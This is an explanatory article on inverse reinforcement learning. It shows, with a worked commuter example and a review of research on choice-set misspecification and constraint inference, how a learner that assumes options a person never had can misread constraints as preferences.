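# Misattributing constraints to preferences in inverse reinforcement learning

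## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer preferences from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives states and actions numerical scores, and looks for behaviour that collects a high total. IRL instead starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour roughly maximises. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention uses in the study of animal behaviour and in engineering, where people often cannot write a good reward function by hand. They also relate IRL to revealed preference, the practice in economics of inferring preferences from choices.

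To infer a person's preferences from their choices, a learner (the program that does the inferring) needs some idea of what else the person could have chosen. Someone who never drives to work may dislike driving or may not own a car. A learner that assumes this person owns a car will conclude that they dislike driving, and so mistake a constraint for a preference.

Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem for control engineering in 1964, asking what function a control rule optimises, given the rule and the system it controls. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem to reinforcement learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Recent work applies IRL to language models, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys it. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs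 in language models* (2025) distinguishes IRL, which uses demonstrations, from the more familiar reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between outputs.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

IRL usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions the agent can take. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, and an initial distribution gives the probability of each starting state. The reward function R scores each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

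A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The trajectory's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, which is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory from which a learner makes inferences.

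In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an agent has an unknown reward function and follows a policy that depends on it. The learner sees the policy, or demonstrations sampled from it, and tries to recover the reward function as closely as possible. The learner may or may not know the transition function and the discount factor, but it generally has to know the sets of states and actions, since a policy maps states to actions. Skalse and Abate mention this last requirement only in a footnote, but much of the trouble with constraints comes from it.

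Even a learner with all of this information cannot tell which reward function the agent has, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward function stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, but that observing the same agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can narrow it down.

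The ambiguity matters if the aim is to find out what the person wants or to use the learned reward in another environment. If the aim is only to imitate the demonstrator, a wrong reward function is good enough as long as it produces the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that, for the usual models of choice, the ambiguity is harmless while the learned reward is used in the environment it came from, but good results are not guaranteed in a new one.

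### The noisily rational likelihood

Every IRL method needs an assumption about how reward turns into behaviour. The simplest is that the person always does the best thing. People make mistakes, though, and they vary, so most methods assume noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward:

P(option) = exp(reward of the option) / sum of exp(reward) over the option set

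Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Many versions multiply the reward by a parameter β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that β = 0 gives completely random choice and larger values approach perfect optimisation. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves their product unchanged, so the examples below set β to 1. When choices have later consequences, a common version replaces the immediate reward with the expected return from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards.

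The learner uses the formula in reverse. It computes how probable the observed choices would be under each candidate reward function and favours the candidates that make them probable. A Bayesian learner multiplies that likelihood by a prior, its initial belief over reward functions. Other learners take the reward function with the highest likelihood. With either method, the data can now contradict a reward of zero everywhere, because under noisy rationality that reward implies that the person picks every option equally often.

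For example, there are three ways for a commuter to get to work: car (speed 2), bus (speed 1) and walking (speed 0). The reward of each is w times its speed, where w measures how much the commuter cares about speed. The true value of w is 1. The commuter has no car. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a neighbour who has the same w and owns a car.

| Option | Speed | exp(reward) | Share of trips, commuter without a car | Share of trips, neighbour with a car |
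|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 7.39 | 0% | 66.5% |
| Bus | 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 24.5% |
| Walk | 0 | 1.00 | 26.9% | 9.0% |

A learner who knows that the commuter has no car sets the probability of taking the bus, exp(w) / (exp(w) + 1), equal to 0.731 and solves for w. This gives the correct answer, w = ln(0.731/0.269) = 1. Estimates from finite records have some sampling error. For example, 73 bus trips out of 100 would give an estimate of 0.99 with a standard error of about 0.23. A learner who assumed that the commuter was perfectly rational would wrongly conclude that w = 0, because a perfect optimiser who sometimes takes the bus and sometimes walks must be indifferent between the two.

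The commuter and the neighbour care about speed equally but behave quite differently. In the formula, they differ only in the denominator. The commuter's sum has two terms and comes to 3.72, while the neighbour's has three and comes to 11.11. A learner that puts the wrong terms into the sum will fit a different w to the same trips.

The odds of bus against walking, however, are 2.72 to 1 for both people, because the exponential formula is a case of a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this rule, the odds between two options never depend on what else is in the set. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates the equivalence between this condition and Luce's axiom.

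People do not quite obey that condition. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, recruited 80 people online and showed some of them two equally short paths around an obstacle; 47.5% chose the left one. Other participants saw the same two paths plus two near-copies of the right-hand one. The noisily rational model then predicts 23% for the left path, since there are now three alternatives to it, but 41% of this second group chose it. So it matters how finely the options are divided, as well as which ones are included. Counting three bus lines as three options lowers the predicted chance that a commuter walks, even if the commuter thinks of all three as "the bus".

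### Whole trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same form to complete trajectories. They describe a path by its feature counts, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and take its reward to be the weighted sum of those counts:

P(path) = exp(weights · feature counts) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the paths that the model allows. The name comes from the justification for the formula. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the average feature counts in the demonstrations, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because it adds no preference among paths beyond what the averages require. This derivation holds for environments without randomness. For environments with randomness, they use an approximation, which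 later work replaced with a version called maximum causal entropy.

The learner fits the weights by matching averages. At each step, it compares the average feature counts in the demonstrations with those its current weights predict, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The commuter's only feature is speed, which averages 0.731 over the recorded trips. With bus and walking as the options, the model predicts that average when w = 1. The predicted average is calculated over the whole assumed option set (the options the learner treats as available to the person), so the set affects each step of the fitting.

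Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They learned weights for 22 features and tested the model on 7,403 held-out trips. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a simple model that predicts the fastest route. During training they summed over "a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths" instead of all possible paths, which made the computation faster and excluded most routes that go in circles. This was a sensible engineering choice, but it also meant that the modellers decided which routes the drivers were choosing between.

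Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explain why such decisions are hard to avoid. When an experimenter shows a person two robot motions and asks which is better, the option set is explicit. When the person gives a demonstration instead, the set is implicit, and the learner typically assumes that the person was choosing among all possible trajectories. Jeon and colleagues count the implicit set as an advantage, since the person searches a space far too large to display, and also as a risk, because "we may get it wrong".

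Constraints are easy to add to this scheme. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the exponential formula but drop from the sum every trajectory that violates a constraint. The remaining trajectories have the same rewards and relative odds as before, and their probabilities rise so that they still add up to one.

### Why an option goes untaken

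Suppose the records contain no car trips. The commuter may dislike driving. The commuter may lack a car, a licence or the money for either, which are all forms of incapacity. A court may have prohibited the commuter from driving, and the commuter obeys. Parking may be so expensive that driving is seldom worth it. Or the commuter may not have noticed that a car-sharing scheme has opened nearby.

Dislike and cost belong in the reward because they lower an option's value without removing it from the sum, and a large enough gain can outweigh them. If the commuter had a car but parking lowered the reward for driving by 2.5 units, driving would be worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the formula would still assign it 14% of trips. If parking lowered the reward by 10 units, driving would account for about one trip in 11,000, which no realistic record would distinguish from having no car.

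Incapacity and prohibition both remove an option from the feasible set, the options the person could in fact have taken, whatever its reward. Scobee and Sastry illustrate both with a generic model of a car that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, a speed limit may prohibit anything above 100 km/h, and a particular engine may be incapable of more than 4 m/s². Speeds and accelerations above these limits are then missing from the data, and the model treats the two absences alike. They differ when circumstances change, because a better engine removes the incapacity but leaves the speed limit in force. A prohibition also removes an option only if the person obeys it. For someone who would speed to reach a hospital, the limit works more like a reduction in the reward for speeding.

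An option can be feasible but play no part in a choice because the person didn't notice it. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a generalised form of Luce's model in which the sum covers only the options that survive a preliminary elimination or get the person's attention. In that model, an overlooked option and an impossible one have the same effect on behaviour. A person's lack of information can also mislead a learner in other ways. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge would infer that they wanted a walk.

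Transport researchers, who have fitted choice models to commuters for decades, address the problem openly. In his lecture slides *Logit with multiple alternatives*, Bierlaire asks how to model "awareness" and what exactly "unreachable" means, then adopts fixed rules: a car is available to anyone with a driving licence and a car in the household, and walking is available for trips shorter than 4 km. These rules are crude, but they are explicit, so others can check them.

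For sequences of decisions the standard way to write constraints down is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds to an MDP one or more cost functions, separate from the reward, each with a limit ε. The agent maximises expected discounted reward on the condition that

expected discounted sum of costs ≤ ε, for each cost function.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the limit to separate hard constraints from soft ones. A constraint is hard if the limit, ε, equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, which researchers commonly set to zero. Since costs are never negative, the average can be zero only if the agent never takes a trajectory with a positive cost. A soft constraint has a higher limit, which some trajectories may exceed if others stay low enough to bring the average down. If each car trip costs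 1 and the commuter makes a single trip, ε = 0 rules the car out, while ε = 0.1 allows driving with a probability of up to 0.1. Even a soft constraint differs from a penalty, which is a finite negative reward, because the constraint caps how often something happens and a bigger reward does not raise the cap. The survey warns that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most methods for inferring constraints take the reward as given.

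In all the cases so far, constraints affect what the learner infers about a person's wants, but not the wants themselves. Deprivation can also change what a person wants. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated these adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people who live with lasting deprivation may come to desire little, so their contentment is poor evidence that they are doing well. If the commuter still wants to get to work quickly and a learner infers otherwise, the learner has misread a preference, and correcting the option set will fix the mistake. If years without a car have made the commuter indifferent to speed, a learner that infers w = 0 is right about the present preference. Whether anyone should act on that preference is an ethical question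 that correcting the option set cannot answer.

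## What goes wrong when the learner assumes options the person never had?

The commuter without a car has an average speed of 0.731. A learner who believes that the commuter could also have driven looks for the value of w at which the noisily rational model produces that average over three options. With x standing for exp(w), the condition is

(2x² + x) / (x² + x + 1) = 0.731

The only positive solution is x = 0.66, so the learner estimates w at about −0.41, when the true value is 1. The negative estimate wrongly implies that the commuter dislikes getting to work quickly.

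The learner infers the wrong sign because adding the car raises the average expected from someone indifferent to speed. Someone indifferent picks every option equally often, so they average 0.5 when only walking and the bus are available, and 1 when there is also a car. The commuter's 0.731 is well above the first average but below the second. Nobody without a car can average more than 1 in this example, so this learner can never infer a positive w for such a person. Even a commuter who took the bus every day because they hated being slow would seem indifferent to speed.

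More records of the same kind shrink the learner's calculated standard error, from about 0.13 after 100 trips to 0.013 after 10,000, but they do not correct the estimate, which stays near −0.41. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, treat this as a well-understood result about the multinomial logit, the economists' name for the exponential formula. Adding options that a consumer did not have makes the estimates inconsistent, meaning that they do not approach the truth as the data grow. In transport research, Stopher (1980) warned in *Captivity and Choice in Travel-Behavior Models* that including "captive" travellers, who have no real choice, biases a model's coefficients in ways that no later adjustment can remove.

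| Option | Share of trips in the record | Share predicted at w = −0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0% | 20.8% |
| Bus | 73.1% | 31.5% |
| Walk | 26.9% | 47.7% |

Anyone who compared these two columns would notice that something was wrong, but the fitting procedure matches only average speed, which it has done perfectly.

### Why shared features spread the error

Suppose the learner instead gives each option its own reward, with walking fixed at 0. It can then match all three shares. The bus gets a reward of ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, which is correct. The car's reward falls without limit, because any finite value predicts some car trips and the record contains none. (A Bayesian prior against extreme values would keep the car's reward finite, but it would still drop as the records grew.) This learner wrongly infers that the commuter loathes driving, but its other estimates are correct. Under Luce's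 rule, an error in the car's reward does not affect the odds of bus against walking.

A learner with a single weight w for speed cannot lower only the car's reward. It can explain the missing car trips only by lowering w, which changes the reward of every option that has a speed, and so changes how the bus compares with walking.

IRL still usually relies on shared features because they allow predictions about options outside the record. If the city opened a tram with speed 1.5, a learner with separate rewards for each option could not estimate the commuter's reward for it. A learner with a speed weight could do so immediately, though here its estimate would be −0.62 when the true reward is 1.5. Adding a term to the reward for the car alone would absorb the error and bring the speed weight w back to 1, but the modeller would first have to suspect that the car was the source of the error.

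### Five kinds of wrong option set

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about what a person could have done. In their opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and the shopper notices and buys only the expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

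"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" sorts errors into five classes, based on how the robot's assumed option set relates to the set the person really chose from, and on whether the person had access to the best option in the two sets combined. It excludes cases where the person chooses something outside the assumed set, because the robot would then detect that its assumptions were wrong and could fall back on some safe behaviour.

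| Class | Robot's assumed set | Did the person have the best option? | Usual effect on the robot's confidence | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the person's set | Yes | Too high | 0.04 | Not given |
| A2 | Contains the person's set and more | Yes | Too low | −0.04 | Not given |
| A3 | Overlaps with the person's set | Yes | Too high | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| B2 | Contains the person's set and more | No | Too low | 0.228 | 1.64 |
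| B3 | Overlaps with the person's set | No | No clear pattern | 2.059 | 24.73 |

The experiments used four 20-by-20 grids. A route starts in the top-left corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the bottom-right corner, and some squares contain lava. The reward is a weighted sum of the lava crossed, reaching the goal, and a fixed amount for every step. The robot knows the weight on the goal and has to infer the other two. For each grid, Freedman and colleagues collected every route that would be optimal under at least one candidate reward function. They then drew random subsets of that collection as the person's set and the robot's set, with six pairs per class in each grid, for 24 cases per class.

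In each case, a simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set. The robot worked out two beliefs about the reward from that demonstration, one using the person's true set and the other using the wrong set. Freedman and colleagues compared the two beliefs in two ways:

- **Entropy change** is the entropy of the belief from the true set minus the entropy of the belief from the wrong set. A positive change means that the wrong set made the robot overconfident.
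- **Regret** is how much true reward the robot loses by planning with the belief from the wrong set instead of the belief from the true set. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes leads to a better route by luck.

The mean entropy change was 0.256 in class A1 and −0.256 in class A2. The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to how well the robot did. The mean regrets for B2 and B3 come from a minority of bad cases. In B3, the regrets of the 24 cases total about 49, and the worst case accounts for half of that. The standard deviations (0.64 for B2 and 6.38 for B3) imply standard errors of about 0.13 and 1.3, so both means are less than two standard errors from zero. The experiment is better evidence that disastrous cases exist than of how bad a typical case is.

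The disasters happen when the person picks the least bad of several poor options and the robot compares that choice only with better ones. In one example, the simulated person had two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. In the B3 version, the robot's set of assumed options contained the person's route and shorter routes with less lava, so the person's route was the worst in the set. The robot inferred that the person wanted to walk a long way and cross lava, when the opposite was true of both. In the B2 version, the set also included the route the person had rejected. The robot then correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but still wrongly inferred that they liked long routes.

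Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic error in a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, since people tend to take "goal" to mean "end". The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The person therefore demonstrated a long route through some lava, and the robot inferred that the person had rejected the lava-free one. This single wrongly assumed option produced a regret of 0.666 and an entropy change of −0.614. This appears to be another instance of B2.

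### When the errors cancel out

The results for A1 and A2 are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove that this is no accident. Their theorem gives conditions under which a wrong option set causes zero regret on average:

1. The process that produces the two sets is symmetric, so the person is as likely to have set X while the robot assumes Y as the other way round.
2. The person would make the same choice from either set.
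3. The robot updates its belief using the noisily rational formula and then maximises expected reward.

The proof swaps the two sets in any given pair. The person's choice stays the same, so the robot ends up with the same two beliefs, but the right and wrong ones are switched. This reverses the sign of the regret without changing its size. Both versions of the pair are equally likely, so the regrets cancel.

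The commuter example violates two of these conditions. A commuter who gained a car would drive on 66.5% of trips, so the choice depends heavily on which options are available. The errors are also asymmetric, because a learner that assumes by default that people can do anything will often credit them with options they lack but seldom overlook options they have.

### Is it safer to assume too many options?

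Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers might err on the side of assuming a large set of options, because this makes the harmless class A2 more likely and the dangerous class B3 less likely. The commuter is a counterexample, because assuming a large set reversed the sign of w. The learner's set contains everything the commuter could do plus the car, which is the best of the three options, so the case belongs to B2.

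A larger set is fairly safe only if the extra options are worse than what the person already had. Suppose the learner wrongly assumed the person could take a slow detour on foot, with speed −1, rather than a car. It would then infer w = 1.44, which is too high but has the right sign. Designers cannot tell in advance whether the extra options are worse, because that depends on the preferences they are trying to learn.

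Econometricians tend to give the opposite advice, because leaving out a real option only loses some data, whereas including one the person never had ruins the estimate. For the neighbour who owns a car, deleting the car trips leaves a record in which 73.1% of trips are by bus, and fitting the model to the remaining bus and walking trips gives the correct estimate, w = 1. Crawford and colleagues build on this with "sufficient sets", which are sets of observed choices that must lie within the person's true option set. One example is everything a shopper bought over a period in which the shops' range did not change. For the commuter, the sufficient set is bus and walking, which gives the correct estimate without our needing to know whether a car was available.

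*A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (2022) points out that fitting to a subset generally requires a correction that depends on how the subset was drawn. In *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) accepted that their original condition was wrong and fixed it by requiring the sets to treat their members symmetrically. The basic argument also assumes Luce's rule, which people do not follow exactly. Finally, using a sufficient set discards genuine refusals. If the neighbour owned a car but never drove it because they disliked it, the method would drop the car and fail to detect the dislike.

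The two pieces of advice conflict partly because they are about different data. Crawford and colleagues are considering many noisy choices, so the relative frequencies of the remaining options provide plenty of information. In the gridworlds, the robot sees a single perfect choice, and almost everything it can learn comes from the alternatives the person passed over.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that randomly drawn option sets are unrealistic, and all of their humans were simulated. Economists have found signs of the problem in real choices. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues examined which car insurance deductibles households chose. Under their model, the choices of more than three in four households can be explained only if those households were choosing from just some of the available deductibles. Some may have ruled out low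 deductibles because the premiums were too high for their budget. A standard analysis would attribute this to their attitude to risk.

### How sensitive is IRL to wrong models of people?

Assuming the wrong option set is one of many mistakes a learner can make about a person, and Steinhardt and Evans discuss it alongside mistakes about what people know and how they plan. In one of their simulations, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes she is rational, apart from random noise, is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. A learner that allows for procrastination never reaches that conclusion.

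They also explain why good predictions are weak evidence that a model has the right goal. Someone might do boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that has the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily do worse.

Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter in general. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified which errors in the model of behaviour leave the inferred reward essentially correct, given unlimited data. In a summary for general readers, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), they report that the assumption of perfect optimality is highly sensitive to errors, while noisy rationality tolerates at least moderate ones,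 including any error in the amount of noise. Neither assumption tolerates a wrong discount factor or transition function.

The last result applies directly to constraints, because a missing car can be described as an error in the transition function. The commuter can "try to drive", and the learner assumes this gets them to work when it doesn't get them there. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that no guarantee can keep the distance between the true and learned reward functions below 0.5, however small the error in the transition function. At a distance of 0.5, two reward functions are almost unrelated.

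A tiny error can do this. Suppose the learner assumes a bus is late on 1 trip in 100. The learner can infer only the average reward of taking it from the person's behaviour, and many combinations give the same average. An on-time bus and a late bus could both be worth 1, or an on-time bus could be worth 11 and a late one −989, because 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 989 = 1. If the bus is really late on 2 trips in 100, the first combination still averages 1, but the second averages −9.

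Rewards like −989 are far-fetched, and Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem. Such restrictions can also cause errors, as the commuter example shows. Allowing the learner only a single weight on speed rules out anything as strange as the second combination, but it also let the missing car distort the comparison between bus and walking.

Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny differences in behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. A commuter with w = 0.01 takes the bus on 50.25% of trips and one with w = −0.01 takes it on 49.75%, yet they rank the options in opposite orders. Mistaking one commuter for the other is a maximal error under Skalse and Abate's distance measure, which doesn't account for the strength of preferences. In practice, confusing two people who barely care about speed would seldom do much harm.

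Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They prove that an adversary could design a small bias in human behaviour that causes a very large error in the inferred reward, but the adversary has to alter behaviour at exactly the points in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, roughly that the likelihood has a single well-defined peak, they show that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the error in the human model, so a more accurate human model guarantees a lower limit on the reward error.

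Hong and colleagues tested this on gridworlds and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The simulated players underestimated randomness, misjudged how the lander would respond, were short-sighted or were still learning. In every case, small errors in the learner's model of the player went with small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 real people playing and trained a policy to imitate them. As they gradually moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards that policy, the inferred reward steadily improved. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny for two rewards that rank every policy in opposite orders. They also object that the extra condition is hard to interpret.

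Even if Hong and colleagues are right, their result does little for the commuter, because assuming a car that isn't there is not a small error. They measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between the true probability of each choice and the probability the model gives it. For an imaginary option, this works out as

divergence = −ln(1 − p)

where p is how often the person would choose the option if they had it. The commuter would drive on 66.5% of trips, which gives 1.09. For the slow detour, p is 9% and the divergence is only 0.09. An option that the person would hardly ever use can be added to the set almost for free, while a missing option that they would have loved produces a large error.

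Three papers from 2026 relax other assumptions about the person. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider records that lack information the person had at the time. In healthcare, for instance, this gap can make a sensible decision look like a mistake. They search for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the person's policy stays fixed while the learner watches. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for people who are slightly mistaken about their task, but only if a reward close to the true one explains what they do. The commuter example does not meet this condition, because with a car in the assumed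 set, the reward that best explains the trips is −0.41, far from the true value of 1.

### When a helper acts on the mistake

Suppose an assistant arranges the commuter's travel and can offer a lift by car, a bus ticket or a walking route. With w = −0.41, it values the lift at −0.83, the bus at −0.41 and walking at 0, so it sends the commuter on foot, the worst option for someone who wants to arrive quickly. An assistant that had learned a separate reward for each option would do somewhat better, because it would correctly prefer the bus to walking. But it would still never offer the lift, because it has inferred that the commuter strongly dislikes cars.

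Both assistants withhold the one thing the commuter lacked and would most like to have. In the noisily rational model, this happens because the learner's error grows with how much the person would gain from the missing option. Economists often measure what a set of options is worth to someone by the logarithm of the sum in the formula's denominator. By that measure, gaining a car would be worth ln(11.11/3.72) = 1.09 to the commuter, which equals the error in the learner's model.

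The mistake can also persist because an assistant that never offers a lift never sees the commuter accept one, and each further week of bus trips and walks makes it more confident in its wrong estimate. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its assumed option set with the person. Even offering a lift on ten mornings would help reveal the mistake, since the commuter would accept about seven times, while the assistant with w = −0.41 would predict about two.

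## How can hidden constraints be inferred when the reward is known?

If the learner already knows what the commuter wants, it can work out from their trips whether they had a car, instead of asking them. Suppose the learner knows that w = 1 and sees the commuter take the bus every day. Someone with that reward would rather drive, so something must be stopping this commuter. The learner can therefore remove the car from the option set instead of lowering its estimate of w.

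Researchers call this inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). It usually takes the reward as given and infers what is missing from the option set.

### Better paths that nobody took

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm for robots. The algorithm is given the demonstrator's start and end points, possible movements, and the quantity the demonstrator is trying to minimise, such as path length (equivalent to a reward with the opposite sign), but not which places are off limits. If the demonstrator takes the best permitted path, every shorter path to the same goal must cross at least one forbidden place, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. One safe demonstration therefore supplies many examples of unsafe paths without anyone having to follow them.

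Chou and colleagues assume that the cost is known because a learner that also had to infer the cost could not tell whether a bend in the path avoided a penalty or improved the path in some other way.

They find the shorter paths by hit-and-run sampling, which treats a whole path as a single point in a high-dimensional space. The point's coordinates give the demonstrator's position and movements at every time step. Starting from one shorter path, the algorithm picks a random direction in this space and moves a random distance along it, staying within the set of shorter paths that the demonstrator could physically follow. It then repeats this from the new point. In the long run, it samples all such paths evenly.

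If a shorter path has 20 points, we can infer only that at least one of them is forbidden. To narrow this down, Chou and colleagues also vary short stretches of a demonstration while holding the rest fixed. If the resulting shorter path differs from the demonstration at only one point, that point must be forbidden.

The learner then divides the space into cells and looks for a set of forbidden cells that fits the evidence. No demonstration may contain a forbidden cell, and every better path must contain at least one. To check whether a cell is certainly forbidden, the learner assumes it is permitted and looks for a set that still fits. If no such set exists, the cell must be forbidden.

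Chou and colleagues illustrate the benefit on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sets of forbidden cells.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations alone | Sets that also fit the shorter paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in which of two cells they forbid. At least one of the two is forbidden, but no choice of start and goal has a shorter path that crosses only one of them, so more demonstrations would not help determine whether one or both are forbidden.

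All of this assumes that the demonstrator takes the best path, and people often don't. If a demonstration can cost up to 10% more than the best permitted path, a path that costs slightly less than the demonstration could be safe. When Chou and colleagues recorded people steering a simulated car, they treated paths with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, they lowered the probability of being unsafe steadily from 1 to 0. This experiment had the largest errors of any in the paper.

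Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use the same idea in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They alter an expert's actions for a short stretch, then add the reward earned during that stretch to the value of the best permitted continuation from where it ends. A higher reward during the stretch is not enough on its own to show a violation, since a driver can gain time by speeding into a dead end. They prove that if the total is higher than the expert's, and the expert is optimal, the altered stretch must violate a constraint.

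Their learner has to estimate both the continuation value and how the system moves, so in practice the result is only approximate. In four simulated mazes, the forbidden region it inferred overlapped the true one by an average of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The main earlier method that learns from fixed records scored 0.43, even though it also had access to records that could include violations. Zhang and colleagues' main method still requires a known reward.

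### Which part of a constraint can be learned?

Even with perfect demonstrations, a learner can identify only part of a forbidden region with certainty. To be certain that a cell is forbidden, it needs a path that earns more reward than the demonstration and on which every other point is known to be safe. Since the points just before and after the cell on this path are safe, the cell lies within one step of safe ground. Chou and colleagues conclude that the provable part is at most an outer rim, no thicker than the longest step the demonstrator can take. If time is continuous, this rim shrinks to the region's boundary.

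The rim can also have gaps. Someone walking along a long straight wall is already on the shortest path, so no shorter path cuts through the wall at a single point, and the learner can prove nothing about that stretch. Chou and colleagues fill in the rest by assuming that neighbouring cells tend to be alike. This gave better maps in their experiments but comes with no guarantee.

Describing the constraint by a feature instead of by location can make it much easier to infer. In another of their simulations, a robot crossed hilly ground and had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. The learner had a map of the slopes and recovered this limit exactly from one demonstration. However, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) says that existing methods may need many demonstrations to learn a constraint accurately.

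The learned region may also be too large. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who avoids trees. A car speeding towards a tree, too close to stop or turn, will certainly hit it. A careful driver never gets into that position, so a learner that sees only careful driving cannot distinguish the tree from the space just in front of it. Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal learner recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, provided that the demonstrator is noisy enough to visit every safe state eventually.

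The size of this region depends on the vehicle. Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars avoiding the same circular obstacle, one with about twice as much control over its speed and steering as the other. The learner inferred a larger forbidden region from the less agile car. If the agile car had to avoid that larger region, it would stay further from the obstacle than it needs to.

In the terms of the commuter example, the learner has combined an obstacle with the demonstrator's own incapacity. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several vehicles and keeping only the places that all of them avoid, but they leave this for future work.

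### Ranking constraints by likelihood

Many different constraints can fit the same demonstrations, and Chou and colleagues don't offer a general way to decide which is most plausible. Scobee and Sastry decide by modeling the demonstrator as noisily rational. They start from a nominal model, the learner's model of the task, including its reward, before it adds any hidden constraint.

In Scobee and Sastry's method, a constraint is a set of state–action pairs that cannot occur. A state constraint removes one state, such as a square on a grid, whatever the action. An action constraint removes one action, such as turning left, in every state. A feature constraint removes everything that has some feature, such as all toll roads. Scobee and Sastry treat each state and each action as a feature, so they can compare all three kinds of constraint on a single scale.

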